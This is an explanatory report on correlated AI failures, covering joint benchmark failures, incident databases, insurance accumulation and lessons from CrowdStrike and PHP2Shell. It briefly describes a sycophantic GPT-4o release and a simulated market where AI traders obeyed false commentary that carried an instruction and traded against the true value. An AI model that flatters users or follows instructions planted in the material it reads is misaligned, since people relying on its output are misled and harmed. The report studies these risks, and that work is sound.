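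Frahm and colleagues then tested six ways of estimating χ on simulated datasets of 250, 1,000 and 5,000 points. For a distribution with a true χ of zero, the average estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. One method gave about 0.36 at every sample size. With 5,000 points, its estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across datasets, so an analyst would have been very confident in a wrong answer. The researchers therefore advise first testing whether there is any tail dependence, and comparing several estimators.

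Errors can also hide real dependence. In another of their examples, fitting normal distributions to data with much heavier extremes almost completely hid a strong dependence. Comparing separate records, such as each company's worst day of the year, can hide it too, because those days may fall in different months. *Estimating Concurrent Climate Extremes* (2020) criticises most existing multivariate methods for this reason, since compound events are harmful because their extremes occur within the same window of time.

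Climate researchers have instruments that record the weather whether or not anyone is paying attention. *CDEP Agent* examines how many of the hundreds of compound events a detector finds in such data were noticed or reported by anyone outside climate science. AI researchers usually have to work from reports alone, so their data omits any joint failure that nobody recognised as one.

In the common-shock model of outages, if each day independently has a probability *s* of a shock, the chance of seeing none in *n* days is (1 − *s*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *s* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest daily rate consistent with a shock-free record at 95% confidence. Ninety days without a shock are therefore compatible with one shock a month, and three years without one rule out only shocks that occur more often than about once a year.

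## What data on AI systems show about joint failure

Outage records may cover years without containing a single shared shock. Benchmarks provide data faster, because researchers can test dozens of models on hundreds of questions within days. The unit of observation is then a question instead of a day, and β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers in this way. They ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that anyone can download. The main test used MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options, and a program compared each final answer with the key. All 67 models answered 330 of the questions. On 17 of these, every model's answer differed from the key, so β was 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081).

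Any system that picks one of the models' answers, such as a backup or a vote, must fail on those 17 questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which leaves up to 11.2 points to gain, but gaining them requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen trained a program to make that choice among 15 models on an easier mix of questions. It scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model.

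### Three predictions that fell short

Chen then asked whether the correlations between pairs of models could have predicted β. The simplest prediction uses a one-factor Gaussian copula, with hidden scores like the stress levels in the previous section, except that a low score means a wrong answer. A model's score on a question is

*Z* = √ρ × *U* + √(1 − ρ) × *ξ*

where *U* is common to all models, *ξ* belongs to one model, and both follow a bell curve. Chen also tried a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, and a Clayton copula, which allows the very lowest scores to coincide (its tail dependence was 0.69).

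| | β | Questions out of 330 | Observed β ÷ predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor Gaussian, ρ = 0.78 | 0.021 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian with all pairs | 0.023 | 8 | 2.25 |
| Clayton | 0.026 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Observed | 0.052 | 17 | |

Even the lower end of the observed interval, 0.030, is above all three predictions. However, the 2.25 is probably a little too high. No 67 variables could have had all 2,211 correlations at once, so Chen replaced the correlations with the nearest consistent set. This lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which lowered the prediction.

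The gap widened steadily with group size in random subsets of the AI models, reaching 2.5 for all 67. There is no gap for two models because the one-factor model is fitted to pairs. The Gaussian assumption is therefore less of a risk for a hospital with one backup than for an insurer that covers products built on dozens of models.

### The error that made the gap look thirtyfold

An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap at about thirty times. It scored each answer as 0 or 1, calculated the ordinary correlation between two models' scores, and mistakenly used that as ρ in the Gaussian model. But ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is stronger than the correlation that remains after they are reduced to right or wrong. In the example of fifty deployments, a correlation of 0.50 between visible failures required a correlation of 0.88 between hidden stress levels.

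The right correlation to use in a Gaussian copula is the *tetrachoric correlation*, the value of ρ at which two hidden scores fall below their thresholds together as often as the two models failed together. On MATH-500, the ordinary correlation was 0.53 and the tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. Using the ordinary correlation predicts a β of only 0.0016, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Putting the correlation of 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues reported between AI judges directly into a Gaussian copula would probably be the same error.

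### What Chen means by a common-mode component

Chen attributes the remaining gap to a "common-mode atom", a small set of questions on which all the models fail together. These questions are like the days with a common shock in the previous section, and they would explain why the gap widens as the group grows.

Chen infers this component from what the three predictions leave unexplained and doesn't identify what the 17 questions have in common. The questions may be very hard, they may cover something missing from every model's training data, or the answer key may be wrong.

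### Harder mathematics, code and science

Chen repeated the test on harder mathematics problems (MATH-Hard), programming contests, and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β (95% interval) | Observed β ÷ one-factor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 (0.030–0.081) | 2.5 |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 0.044 (0.023–0.073) | 8.3 |
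| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 (0.026–0.176) | 3.1 |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 (0.062–0.220) | Not reported |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | Below 0.03 | None |

Joint failures were slightly rarer on MATH-Hard than on MATH-500. The MATH-Hard ratio was high (8.3) because the models' hidden scores were less correlated there (0.69), which made the prediction smaller. With the MATH-500 correlation of 0.78, the ratio would be 3.3.

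The two GPQA rows draw their questions from the same source, and Chen concludes that the format causes the difference. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess independently among four options, all of them will be wrong about once in three million questions. With 18 models, this happens about once in 180 questions, so part of the difference may come from the smaller pool. Removing the options may also have left some questions without a unique right answer. Five AI judges graded the free responses by majority vote. The number of questions that every model failed would have been 19 if a correct mark had required all five votes, and 3 if it had required only one.

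### Could the answer key be wrong?

A faulty answer key, which could also explain the AI judges' shared errors, would look exactly like a common-mode component. Chen describes no audit of the MATH-500 key. The one-factor model predicts 7 joint failures and Chen counted 17, so about ten faulty questions, or 3% of the set, would account for the difference. The number needed is somewhat higher, because removing those questions would also lower the correlations and therefore the predicted number of joint failures.

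*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model errors from benchmark errors, where the question or reference solution is defective, and grader errors, where the grader rejects a correct answer. Grader errors are a serious possibility on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites one grader that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on this benchmark. Graders of this kind usually make this mistake because of an answer's format or notation. These errors also tend to recur on the same question. If the answer key uses a form that no model uses, the grader will mark every model wrong.

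Chen found and corrected one grading fault, which had shifted a model's score by 26 percentage points. But the best score of 83.6% still seems low for the leading models of mid-2026. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, reached about 76% on MATH-500. Missing answers can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), only 398 of 450 outputs from Qwen models on mathematics questions contained an answer under a fixed length limit. Missing answers are less of a concern in Chen's results because Chen reran truncated answers.

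In other benchmarks, a question that every model misses may itself be faulty or have a wrong answer key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. Of the three that the paper prints, one refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, another has a garbled correct option, and on the third every model chose the same answer, which differed from the key. No clinician had checked the 107 questions, so the paper recommends reviewing them and doesn't call them confirmed errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faulty labels in older benchmarks reappear in newer ones built from them.

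But when models agree with each other against the answer key, the models are often wrong. After an earlier audit of its benchmark, *Physics* (2025) checked 157 answers in the key where two Qwen models agreed on a different answer. It confirmed errors in only six of them. Two related models are more likely to share a mistake than 67 models from 21 providers, so the key may be wrong more often in Chen's case.

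The programming test is better protected against grading errors because Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. The observed β was still 3.1 times the one-factor prediction (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2) and 1.7 times the prediction from all pairs, but this result rests on five problems. Joint failures are therefore probably more common than pairwise correlation predicts, but how much more is uncertain, and the MATH-500 ratio of 2.5 shouldn't go into an insurance model as it stands.

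### Why a benchmark is not a set of deployments

The models in Chen's test all received the same question, which most deployments don't, so a β of 5% doesn't mean that deployments fail together on 5% of days. The test also leaves out the power cuts, updates and withdrawals that have disabled whole products, and the staff who may catch a wrong answer.

Benchmarks may understate joint failure because their inputs are usually clean. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on increasingly corrupted inputs. The number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 103 and then 122, while the number that only one model failed fell to 35 and then 28. A damaged data feed that reaches many organisations could similarly cause models that normally fail on different inputs to fail together.

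### The study that found a good Gaussian fit

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few months before Chen. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false ones, gave them to 12 models, and fitted a Gaussian copula with the tetrachoric method. The average correlation was 0.55. The number of models that failed on each question closely matched the copula's predictions, including for the rare questions that nine or more models missed.

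Their model also gives a limit for voting. If every model has accuracy *a* and every pair has hidden correlation ρ, the error rate of even an unlimited number of models can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For models that are 80% accurate, with ρ = 0.55, the limit is about 13%. In the same model β falls to zero, because with enough models somebody always gets the answer right, but the majority still gets it wrong.

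The two studies conflict less than Chen suggests. Chen's results imply a smaller gap with 12 models than with 67. True-or-false questions also give every guess an even chance of being right, which makes unanimous failure rare, and Chen found no joint failures on multiple-choice GPQA either. Turkmen and colleagues checked the copula on the same data they fitted it to, which made the test fairly easy. The Gaussian copula seems adequate for a dozen models that choose between given answers, but Chen's results are a reason to distrust it for large groups of models with open-ended tasks, which are closer to how organisations use AI.

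### What incident databases count

Incident records have the advantage of describing real deployments. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to search hundreds of millions of news articles, mostly in English and Chinese, and found 54,386. Most of the difference comes from how the two sources find and define incidents.

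| Source | How it finds incidents | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Public submissions, mainly of news reports | A harmful event or continuing episode, including later lawsuits | 1,200 incidents in October 2025 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Editors select cases | Incidents and controversies | Over 4,500 reports |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software groups news reports | Actual harm and hazards that could cause it | 6,129 incidents of actual harm that the first two lacked |
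| RiskNet | AI screens news archives and existing databases | A group of reports that software matches to one another | 54,386 incidents |

The number of incidents counted depends heavily on the rule for grouping reports. Zhang and colleagues put a report into a group only if it matched every report already there. When they required only one match, more than 260,000 of their 264,776 reports merged into a single incident. The stricter rule also made mistakes, splitting 351 known incidents into 476.

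Joint failures are hard to study through incident databases because a database may record one as a single incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. A shared fault that hit fifty hospitals might likewise appear as one entry, or as fifty if local newspapers reported on each hospital.

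### Heavy-tailed news coverage

Most incidents in RiskNet received little coverage. About 30% have a single report, the average is 4.87, and the most heavily covered incident has 151. Among incidents with more coverage, the number with *n* reports falls roughly as *n*^−2.53. The share with more than *n* reports therefore falls roughly as *n*^−1.53, so about a third as many incidents have more than 100 reports as have more than 50. The maximum of 151 may be too low, because the software retrieved only 150 candidates in each of its two searches for matching reports and may have split heavily covered incidents into several groups.

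This heavy tail describes press attention, which is a poor measure of harm. A heavy tail in one quantity is also not evidence of tail dependence, which is a relationship between the extremes of two quantities, such as failures in banking and failures in hospitals.

### Why the databases give no estimate of χ

Estimating χ between two sectors requires a measure of failure for each over the same periods, which the databases don't provide. Many of their dates are too vague. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents closely, but the records gave no start date for 865 of them, so they used the date a database listed the incident instead. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars.

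Those cars also allow a rare check on the AIID's completeness, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. In the period that Abraham and colleagues compared, the AIID listed at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, which was not statistically significant even after allowing for a delay of up to six months. If the AIID doesn't track monthly changes in collisions in one closely watched industry, it is unlikely to show whether failures in several industries peak in the same months.

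Newspapers may ignore quiet failures in dull industries, which would hide a real connection between failures in different sectors. A burst of public interest in AI could also raise the number of reports in every sector at once, making unrelated failures look connected. Companies could fill some of the gaps, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The EU's AI Act requires some serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has to combine or publish those reports.

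Even with perfect dates, the data would contain very few extreme months. The period from January 2016 to August 2026 has 128 months, so the worst 5% is six months per sector. RiskNet's records also include a grade for the severity of harm but no monetary amount, which insurers would need to estimate losses.

### What modellers use instead

Without such data, modellers make an assumption about dependence and calculate the consequences. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, Gomes (2026) adapts insurers' methods to AI subscriptions, where a few heavy users can cost a provider far more than they pay. The method is to model how often a customer uses the service and how much each use costs, then simulate the total cost many times. The provider holds enough in reserve that the total has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding premiums plus the reserve. A Pareto distribution can represent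 the costs of the most expensive events. The same method would work for AI failures, with incidents in place of uses.

Gomes starts by assuming that customers are independent and relaxes that assumption later. It is harmless for ordinary variation in use but dangerous for failures. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each one's annual losses have a standard deviation of twice their average. If the losses are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 2% of its average. With a correlation of 0.01 between customers, this rises to 20%. No existing record of AI losses could be used to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

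*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers that approve an action if two agree. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of runs, and changing the models' labels only reduced this to 96.8%. Giving the reviewers separate evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed these relations into the simulation, so the figures reflect their assumptions and don't measure how often real reviewers share bad evidence.

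Mengesha and colleagues would accept expert judgement when no usable data exist, but they advise against giving any estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range for the rate of shocks across several sectors may well be wider than that, since once a month and once a decade differ by a factor of 120. A planner can still compare several rates and see which decisions change.

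### The records that would help

Better estimates would require records of ordinary operation as well as failures. For self-driving cars, California collects the miles driven each year along with the collisions, so analysts can calculate a collision rate.

| What each organisation would record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each failure, on a common clock | Checking whether failures overlapped |
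| Type of failure, work disrupted and cost | Identifying each sector's worst periods |
| Model version, provider and cloud region | Telling a common cause from a coincidence |
| Requests or hours of use, including days without failures | Turning counts into rates |

Companies may be reluctant to reveal their suppliers and losses, though a regulator or an insurers' association could collect the records in confidence and publish only totals. Chen's 17 joint failures narrowed β only to between 0.030 and 0.081, and collecting even that many would take more than eight years if shared shocks occur twice a year. Few of the models in use at the start would still be running at the end.

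## When a shared fault reaches several sectors at once

Until organisations keep such records, nobody can calculate how often one fault will harm a bank, a hospital and a benefits office in the same week. For that to happen, all three must use the faulty part, and whatever triggers the fault must reach them at around the same time. Each must then act on the AI's output before anyone checks it, and have no fallback that works in time.

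Suppose a provider updates its base model overnight, and the new version sometimes drops a decimal point.

| | Bank | Hospital | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Screens card payments for fraud | Drafts discharge summaries | Reads income from payslips |
| Time until the first error | Seconds, since payments never stop | Hours, at the next discharge | Up to a week, when the next batch runs |
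| Check before action | None, because software blocks the payment | A doctor signs the summary, perhaps without reading every dose | A caseworker approves the award |
| Fallback | An older filter with fixed rules | Doctors write summaries by hand | Most applications can wait a few days, but urgent ones can't |

The bank's older filter could take over at once, but only if somebody notices that the new one is making errors. A fallback that would work in an outage can therefore go unused when the fault is silent.

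The shares of organisations that meet each condition multiply. Imagine that 40% of 1,000 organisations use the faulty model, half of those meet the trigger in the same week, 5% of those act on the output unchecked, and half of the remainder have no working fallback. The fault then harms

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 organisations

If half of them acted unchecked instead of 5%, it would harm 50. The percentages are invented, but they show how removing human checks could multiply the damage even if the model were no less reliable.

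### Who depends on the same suppliers

About 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, a figure also reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances.

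In the 2024 survey, the top three suppliers had 73% of cloud relationships but only 44% of model relationships and 33% of data relationships, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The rise from 73% to 79% may not be a real increase, because the later figure also includes computing power. The 44% can't be compared directly with the figure of over 80% that Trout and colleagues give for base models, because the two measure different things. Base models made up only 17% of the AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), so most of the model relationships probably involved older or more specialised models.

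Adoption outside finance is harder to measure. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 that put adoption at 16% across the British economy and 21% in finance and real estate. Growth can explain part of the gap, but differences in the samples and in what counted as use probably explain more. Surveys of firms are also a poor guide to adoption in public hospitals and benefits offices. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of general-purpose AI in healthcare and other sectors as highly uneven around the world.

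Even in a concentrated market, a particular bank, hospital and benefits office may use different suppliers. If three providers each had 27% of customers, and each organisation picked a provider at random, all three would share one of the big providers only about 6% of the time (3 × 0.27³). But with hundreds of organisations in each sector, every big provider would have customers in all three. The same is true of cloud computing, where Trout and colleagues estimate that AWS, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of what AI agents run on.

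### Outages and wrong outputs

An outage can disrupt several sectors at once much more easily than a wrong answer can, because it reaches every customer at the same moment and can do harm without anyone acting on a bad output. Outages have already caused this kind of disruption. AWS's failure in October 2025 and the overlapping AI outages of September 2026 affected services that all kinds of organisations use. The harm is less well documented than the loss of service, since status pages list the products that failed but not the effects on hospitals that relied on them.

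If deployments inherit an error from the same base model, each one produces wrong outputs only when it receives the kind of input that triggers the error. This may happen at a bank in March and at a hospital in June. The wrong outputs can appear closer together in time when many systems receive a faulty update or read a false document on the same day.

People also still check much of the output. In the 2026 survey, 80% of financial firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them high autonomy, 凤凰网 reports. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. These figures are reassuring only if people review the output carefully. If a clerk approves every suggestion, an agent with little formal autonomy has almost as much power as one that acts alone.

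The bugs in Claude and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, both in 2025, come closest to a shared fault producing wrong outputs across several sectors. Each reached a great many users, who must have included people in banks, hospitals and government. But neither company reported the damage by sector, so these cases don't establish that several sectors suffered serious harm at the same time. Trout and colleagues describe a near miss, in which a vulnerability affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed confidential customer records. They note that security researchers, not attackers, found most of the documented weaknesses of this kind.

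These cases therefore support the claim that AI outages now affect many sectors at once. It is plausible that wrong outputs do too, but these cases don't prove it. They are also weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many wrong outputs go unnoticed, and a hospital that corrects a wrong dose and a bank that refunds a blocked payment have no particular reason to tell each other.

### A simulated market with one shared mistake

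In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when AI agents act unchecked. They first tested whether different models make similar trading decisions, then put AI traders into a simulated market.

In the first experiment, seven models each responded five times to 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. The researchers averaged each model's five orders for each scenario. If an asset worth $120 costs $100, the $20 gap is a reason to buy, so they used a regression to remove the part of each order that the gap explained. The remainder reflects everything else that influenced the model, such as the trend or an analyst's remark.

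The researchers correlated these remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on users' votes. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs on the first measure and 47% on the second. Because the remainders were correlated, averaging over any number of models could reduce their variance only from 0.021 to 0.010.

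Several features of the experiment weaken the result:

- The remainder isn't necessarily a mistake. Two good models may both react sensibly to an analyst's opinion, and their orders will then be correlated.
- Weaker models may simply answer more erratically. Random variation lowers a correlation even if the models share the same underlying tendencies.
- Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations and the usual significance tests are too confident.

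Ross and colleagues also found no clear effect of two models coming from the same company, and conclude that buying from more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. Their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of those eight include only three same-company pairs, far too few to rule out such an effect.

The second experiment simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. AI traders saw the price, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. *Noise traders* bought and sold at random. After each round, the price changed according to

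new price = old price + *δ* × (units bought − units sold) ÷ number of traders

where a larger *δ* means that orders move the price further. The researchers measured the *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value. Each simulated market used only one AI model, and they repeated each setting five times.

Replacing noise traders with AI traders steadily reduced the tracking error. The models that responded most strongly to mispricing corrected it best. This is partly built into the design, because the AI traders, unlike the noise traders, received a good estimate of the right answer.

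The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and every order the AI traders placed still pushed the price towards the true value. In the other, all eight comments said that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When the true value rose to 120, a trader who believed the comments would estimate it at about 92 to 96. With the price at 100, that trader would sell, even though the asset was underpriced.

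| Model | Tracking error with AI traders only, no commentary | Orders in the right direction after false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

The false commentary did more damage when there were more AI traders. When AI traders made up the whole market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

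This market meets all four conditions by design. Every AI trader uses the same model and reads the same claim in the same round, nobody reviews the orders, and trading never stops. The simulation is good evidence that shared information can turn a stabilising influence into a harmful one, but it can't show how often this would happen. In a real market, an investor with better information could profit by buying at 100, which would push the price back up, and an exchange could halt trading. The false commentary also included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions.

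The market experiment had only one asset, so losses could not spread from one market to another or to other sectors, such as hospitals. It also never mixed models from different companies or varied the number of traders. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and the most easily misled, which fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee called on regulators to stress-test the financial system against AI-driven shocks and to bring major AI firms under their oversight by the end of the year (Gerace, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*, 2026). The Bank of England rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was already running scenarios and simulations and studying with foreign counterparts how AI agents might affect trading (Reuters, *Bank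 of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank warns that AI is making operational failures a more prominent threat and tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

### How insurers classify accumulated losses

Insurers call it *accumulation* when one event or trend produces claims under many policies. Trout and colleagues sort its sources for AI into three classes.

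| Class | What connects the losses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Customers depend on one supplier | A flaw in a base model, a cloud region or a popular application |
| Correlation | Separate deployments meet the same outside trigger | An attack that works on every model, or a court ruling that widens liability |
| Systemic risk | AI systems influence one another | Agents at competing banks react to each other's trades |

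Common-cause failures can fall into either of the first two classes, while cascades belong mostly to the third. One event can involve all three. In the simulated market, the traders shared a model, read the same false commentary and responded to prices that their own orders had moved.

Unlike a technical failure, a court ruling can cause an insurer correlated losses from AI systems that failed independently. If a judge decides that companies are liable for their chatbots' advice, thousands of old, unrelated errors may become expensive on the same day. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

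### Exclusions, limits and loss scenarios

According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in policies that never mention AI. Insurers have begun to remove this exposure. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such filings so far. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". That uncertainty is a real practical problem, though brokers also have reason to oppose exclusions because they earn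 their living from selling cover.

Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion, for losses that originate in the base model or its provider. It would protect insurers from the largest accumulated losses but leave a hospital uninsured for the failures it can do least to prevent. It would also be hard to apply. If an assistant invents a dose, the fault may lie in the base model or in the hospital's settings, and it may be impossible to tell which without detailed logs. Trout and two co-authors work for a company that underwrites AI risks and sells a standard for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the records and audits they recommend.

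Specialist insurers offer policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage. They believe private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain, and expect that governments would have to cover losses much beyond that.

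The size of a payout can also depend on whether a repeated error counts as one claim or many. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan expect this to be hard to decide when an AI tool repeats the same mistake. Suppose a policy pays up to £1 million per claim after the customer pays the first £50,000, with no overall cap. If a faulty tool causes 1,000 losses of £20,000 each, the insurer pays £1 million if they count as one claim and nothing if they count separately. If it causes ten losses of £2 million each, the insurer pays £1 million if they count as one claim and £10 million if they count separately. Neither the insurer nor the customer can know in advance which way of counting will favour them.

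Insurers have also started to write loss scenarios. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four in September 2026: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton (2026) explains in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that each would involve different policies. This makes the accumulation of losses harder to see, because one fault at a provider could lead to claims in several departments of the same insurer.

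Underwriters at Lloyd's of London seem fairly relaxed about AI losses. Their trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, surveyed them in 2025 and announced the results in *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (January 2026). They thought downtime from an AI malfunction was more likely than a loss from wrong professional advice, but expected the wrong advice to cost more.

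| Scenario | Likelihood (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Share expecting a loss up to the full policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI malfunction interrupts business | 3.42 | 2.87 | 25% |
| AI gives clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.8 | 58% |

These ratings are opinions, and the Lloyd's Market Association acknowledges that insurers have little data on claims or even on which customers use AI. No scenario received more than 19 responses. The ratings describe the loss from a single policy, which could be modest even if ten thousand customers claimed on the same day. An annex from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) marks one of the original scenarios, an accumulation of several liability risks, as removed. A systemic failure of automated vehicles stayed on the list but was not among the four scenarios with enough responses to analyse.

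Insurers may be exposed in their own operations too. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, describes how insurers could use base models to read claims, estimate costs and set prices, and warns that insurers using the same models would depend on the same predictions and providers. If one of those models failed, an insurer whose claims software ran on it would lose that software just as claims from the failure were arriving.

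## How responders run short when incidents coincide

A shared fault can give responders more work while leaving them less able to do it. An insurer, for example, might lose its claims software just as the claims arrive. Responders need people who understand the fault, people at each affected site, managers who can make decisions, a way to reach everyone, and working tools. The scarcest of these limits how fast they can respond, and adding more of the others hardly helps.

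Responders ran into different limits during two software emergencies, CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 and a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026. Neither was an AI failure, but each reached a vast number of organisations through one shared component.

### CrowdStrike: a quick fix and a slow repair

CrowdStrike's program Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. It regularly receives small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, a file released at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, made Falcon look for a 21st input value when it had only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

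CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file 78 minutes later, which protected any computer that had not yet received it. But computers that had already crashed restarted, loaded the file and crashed again, usually before they could download the correction. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Somebody had to start most of these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file. Each machine with an encrypted disk also required its own 48-digit key, and some administrators reported storing the keys on servers that had crashed too. On July 25, six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that over 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were running again.

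The amount of labour explains the delay. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines needed about 2.1 million hours of work, or a year's work for roughly a thousand people. A company with 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians would have needed 50 hours from each technician. Another hundred engineers at CrowdStrike would not have shortened that time.

Some organisations then reached a second limit. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling program could not keep up with the changes.

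A provider can roll back an AI model on its own servers without this kind of repair. The comparison fits better when organisations run downloaded models on their own computers, when a robot or vehicle has to start properly before it can receive an update, or when wrong records have to be corrected at each site.

### PHP2Shell: too few experts

By some estimates, about 70% of websites use PHP, a free programming language. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. In one of them, if a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could leave unfinished internal data behind and later treat it as valid.

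In this case, expertise ran short long before the emergency. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Few developers knew that part of PHP well enough to choose a repair, those who did had other duties, and the security team decided by consensus. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw at the time, so the delay was more understandable than it looks now.

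On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Fixing it became the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. They eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, and released the fix ten weeks after the reports. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), Daniel Scherzer pushed the final changes at 6:30 in the morning on four hours of sleep. The Foundation had announced Scherzer's arrival only six weeks earlier.

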